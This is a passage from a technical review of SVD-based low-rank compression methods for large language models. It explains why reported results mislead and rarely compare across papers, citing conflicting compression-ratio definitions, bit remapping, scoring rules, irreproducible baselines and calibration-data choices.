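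WikiText-2 perplexity is also misleading here. Excluding Dobi-SVD, which failed on every measure, the methods' ranking by WikiText-2 perplexity is exactly the reverse of their ranking on MMLU mathematics. All the methods used WikiText-2 for calibration. Ranking by C4 perplexity correctly puts ASVD first, but puts MoDeGPT second.

A test can also miss damage if it is too hard for the original model. The uncompressed LLaMA-7B scores 27.8% on MMLU mathematics, and it scores 29.6% after SVD-LLM removes 40% of its parameters. Both scores are close to guessing, so the test cannot detect any loss. When Shao and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most compressed versions lost their accuracy early on GSM8K, where the model generates its answers. Their scores fell less on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

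### Why results from different papers rarely compare

Shao and colleagues also read 76 public comments by reviewers and area chairs on recent SVD papers. Recurring objections included mismatched compression budgets, a narrow choice of models and a lack of speed tests.

Papers define compression ratio in opposite ways. In Sinha and Fleuret's tables, a ratio of 0.6 means that 60% of the parameters remain, whereas in the tables of Hu and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues it means that 60% have been removed. Abbasi and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, calling them "maintenance ratio" and "pruning ratio".

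Papers also differ in which parts of the model they count. Shao and colleagues divide the parameters in the factors by those in the matrices they replaced, so their ratio excludes embedding tables. In Llama 3 8B, removing 20% by this definition shrinks the model by about 17%. LeSTD's ratio covers only attention, and the parameter counts for KnGPT2 and TQCompressor omit the output head. *QuLoC* (2026), which uses photonic quantum hardware to help with low-rank compression, reports a reduction of about 20% for Qwen3.5-4B but doesn't count the model's image encoder.

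Some methods also change the number of bits. Dobi-SVD has an option called remapping, which stores part of the factors at lower precision so that the same memory can hold a higher rank. The effect is large. Sinha and Fleuret list these average accuracies for LLaMA-7B at a nominal 40% reduction:

| Method | Without remapping | With remapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dobi-SVD | 38% | 47% |
| AA-SVD | 44% | 50% |

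AA-SVD is better in both columns. But a reader who compared Dobi-SVD with remapping to AA-SVD without it would conclude the opposite.

Papers also use different scoring rules. The uncompressed LLaMA-7B scores 57% on HellaSwag in Sinha and Fleuret's paper and 75% in Shao and colleagues', probably because Shao and colleagues divide each option's log-probability by the option's length. *QuLoC* normalises by length on five tests but not on WinoGrande.

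Many published comparisons combine results from different set-ups. Sinha and Fleuret took their baselines' results from earlier papers where they could. Dip-SVD's code was not public, so Abbasi and colleagues ran their own method under the conditions described in the Dip-SVD paper and compared the result with the published figures. This is a problem because results often don't reproduce well. With 20% removed from LLaMA-7B, ASVD's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 11.1 in the figures that most papers copy and 8.6 in Shao and colleagues' tests. The uncompressed model scores 5.7 in both, so the discrepancy comes from the compression, not the perplexity measurement.

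For Llama 3.1 8B, the disagreement about ASVD is worse. Hu and colleagues list an average accuracy of 49% with 20% removed, well above guessing. Shao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,011 and an accuracy of 35%, no better than guessing on their tests. An author could make ASVD look like a weak or a strong baseline by choosing which result to cite.

Differences in calibration text also make results hard to compare. Many SVD papers calibrate on the same collection they use to measure perplexity, and the amount of text varies. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, ASVD used 32 sequences, MoDeGPT 128 and the other methods 256, following each method's defaults.

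To find out how much this matters, they compressed Llama 3.1 8B again with four methods, giving each the same calibration data. They scored each model by the share of the original's quality that it kept, averaged over several measures. MoDeGPT was clearly ahead with every calibration text, and the ranking was the same for three different samples of WikiText-2. Basis Sharing scored higher than SVD-LLM with WikiText-2 (0.537 against 0.521) but lower with C4 (0.498 against 0.503). They recommend treating gaps this small as ties. SVD papers often report improvements over one another of only a point or two of accuracy, and they rarely repeat the compression with a second sample of text.
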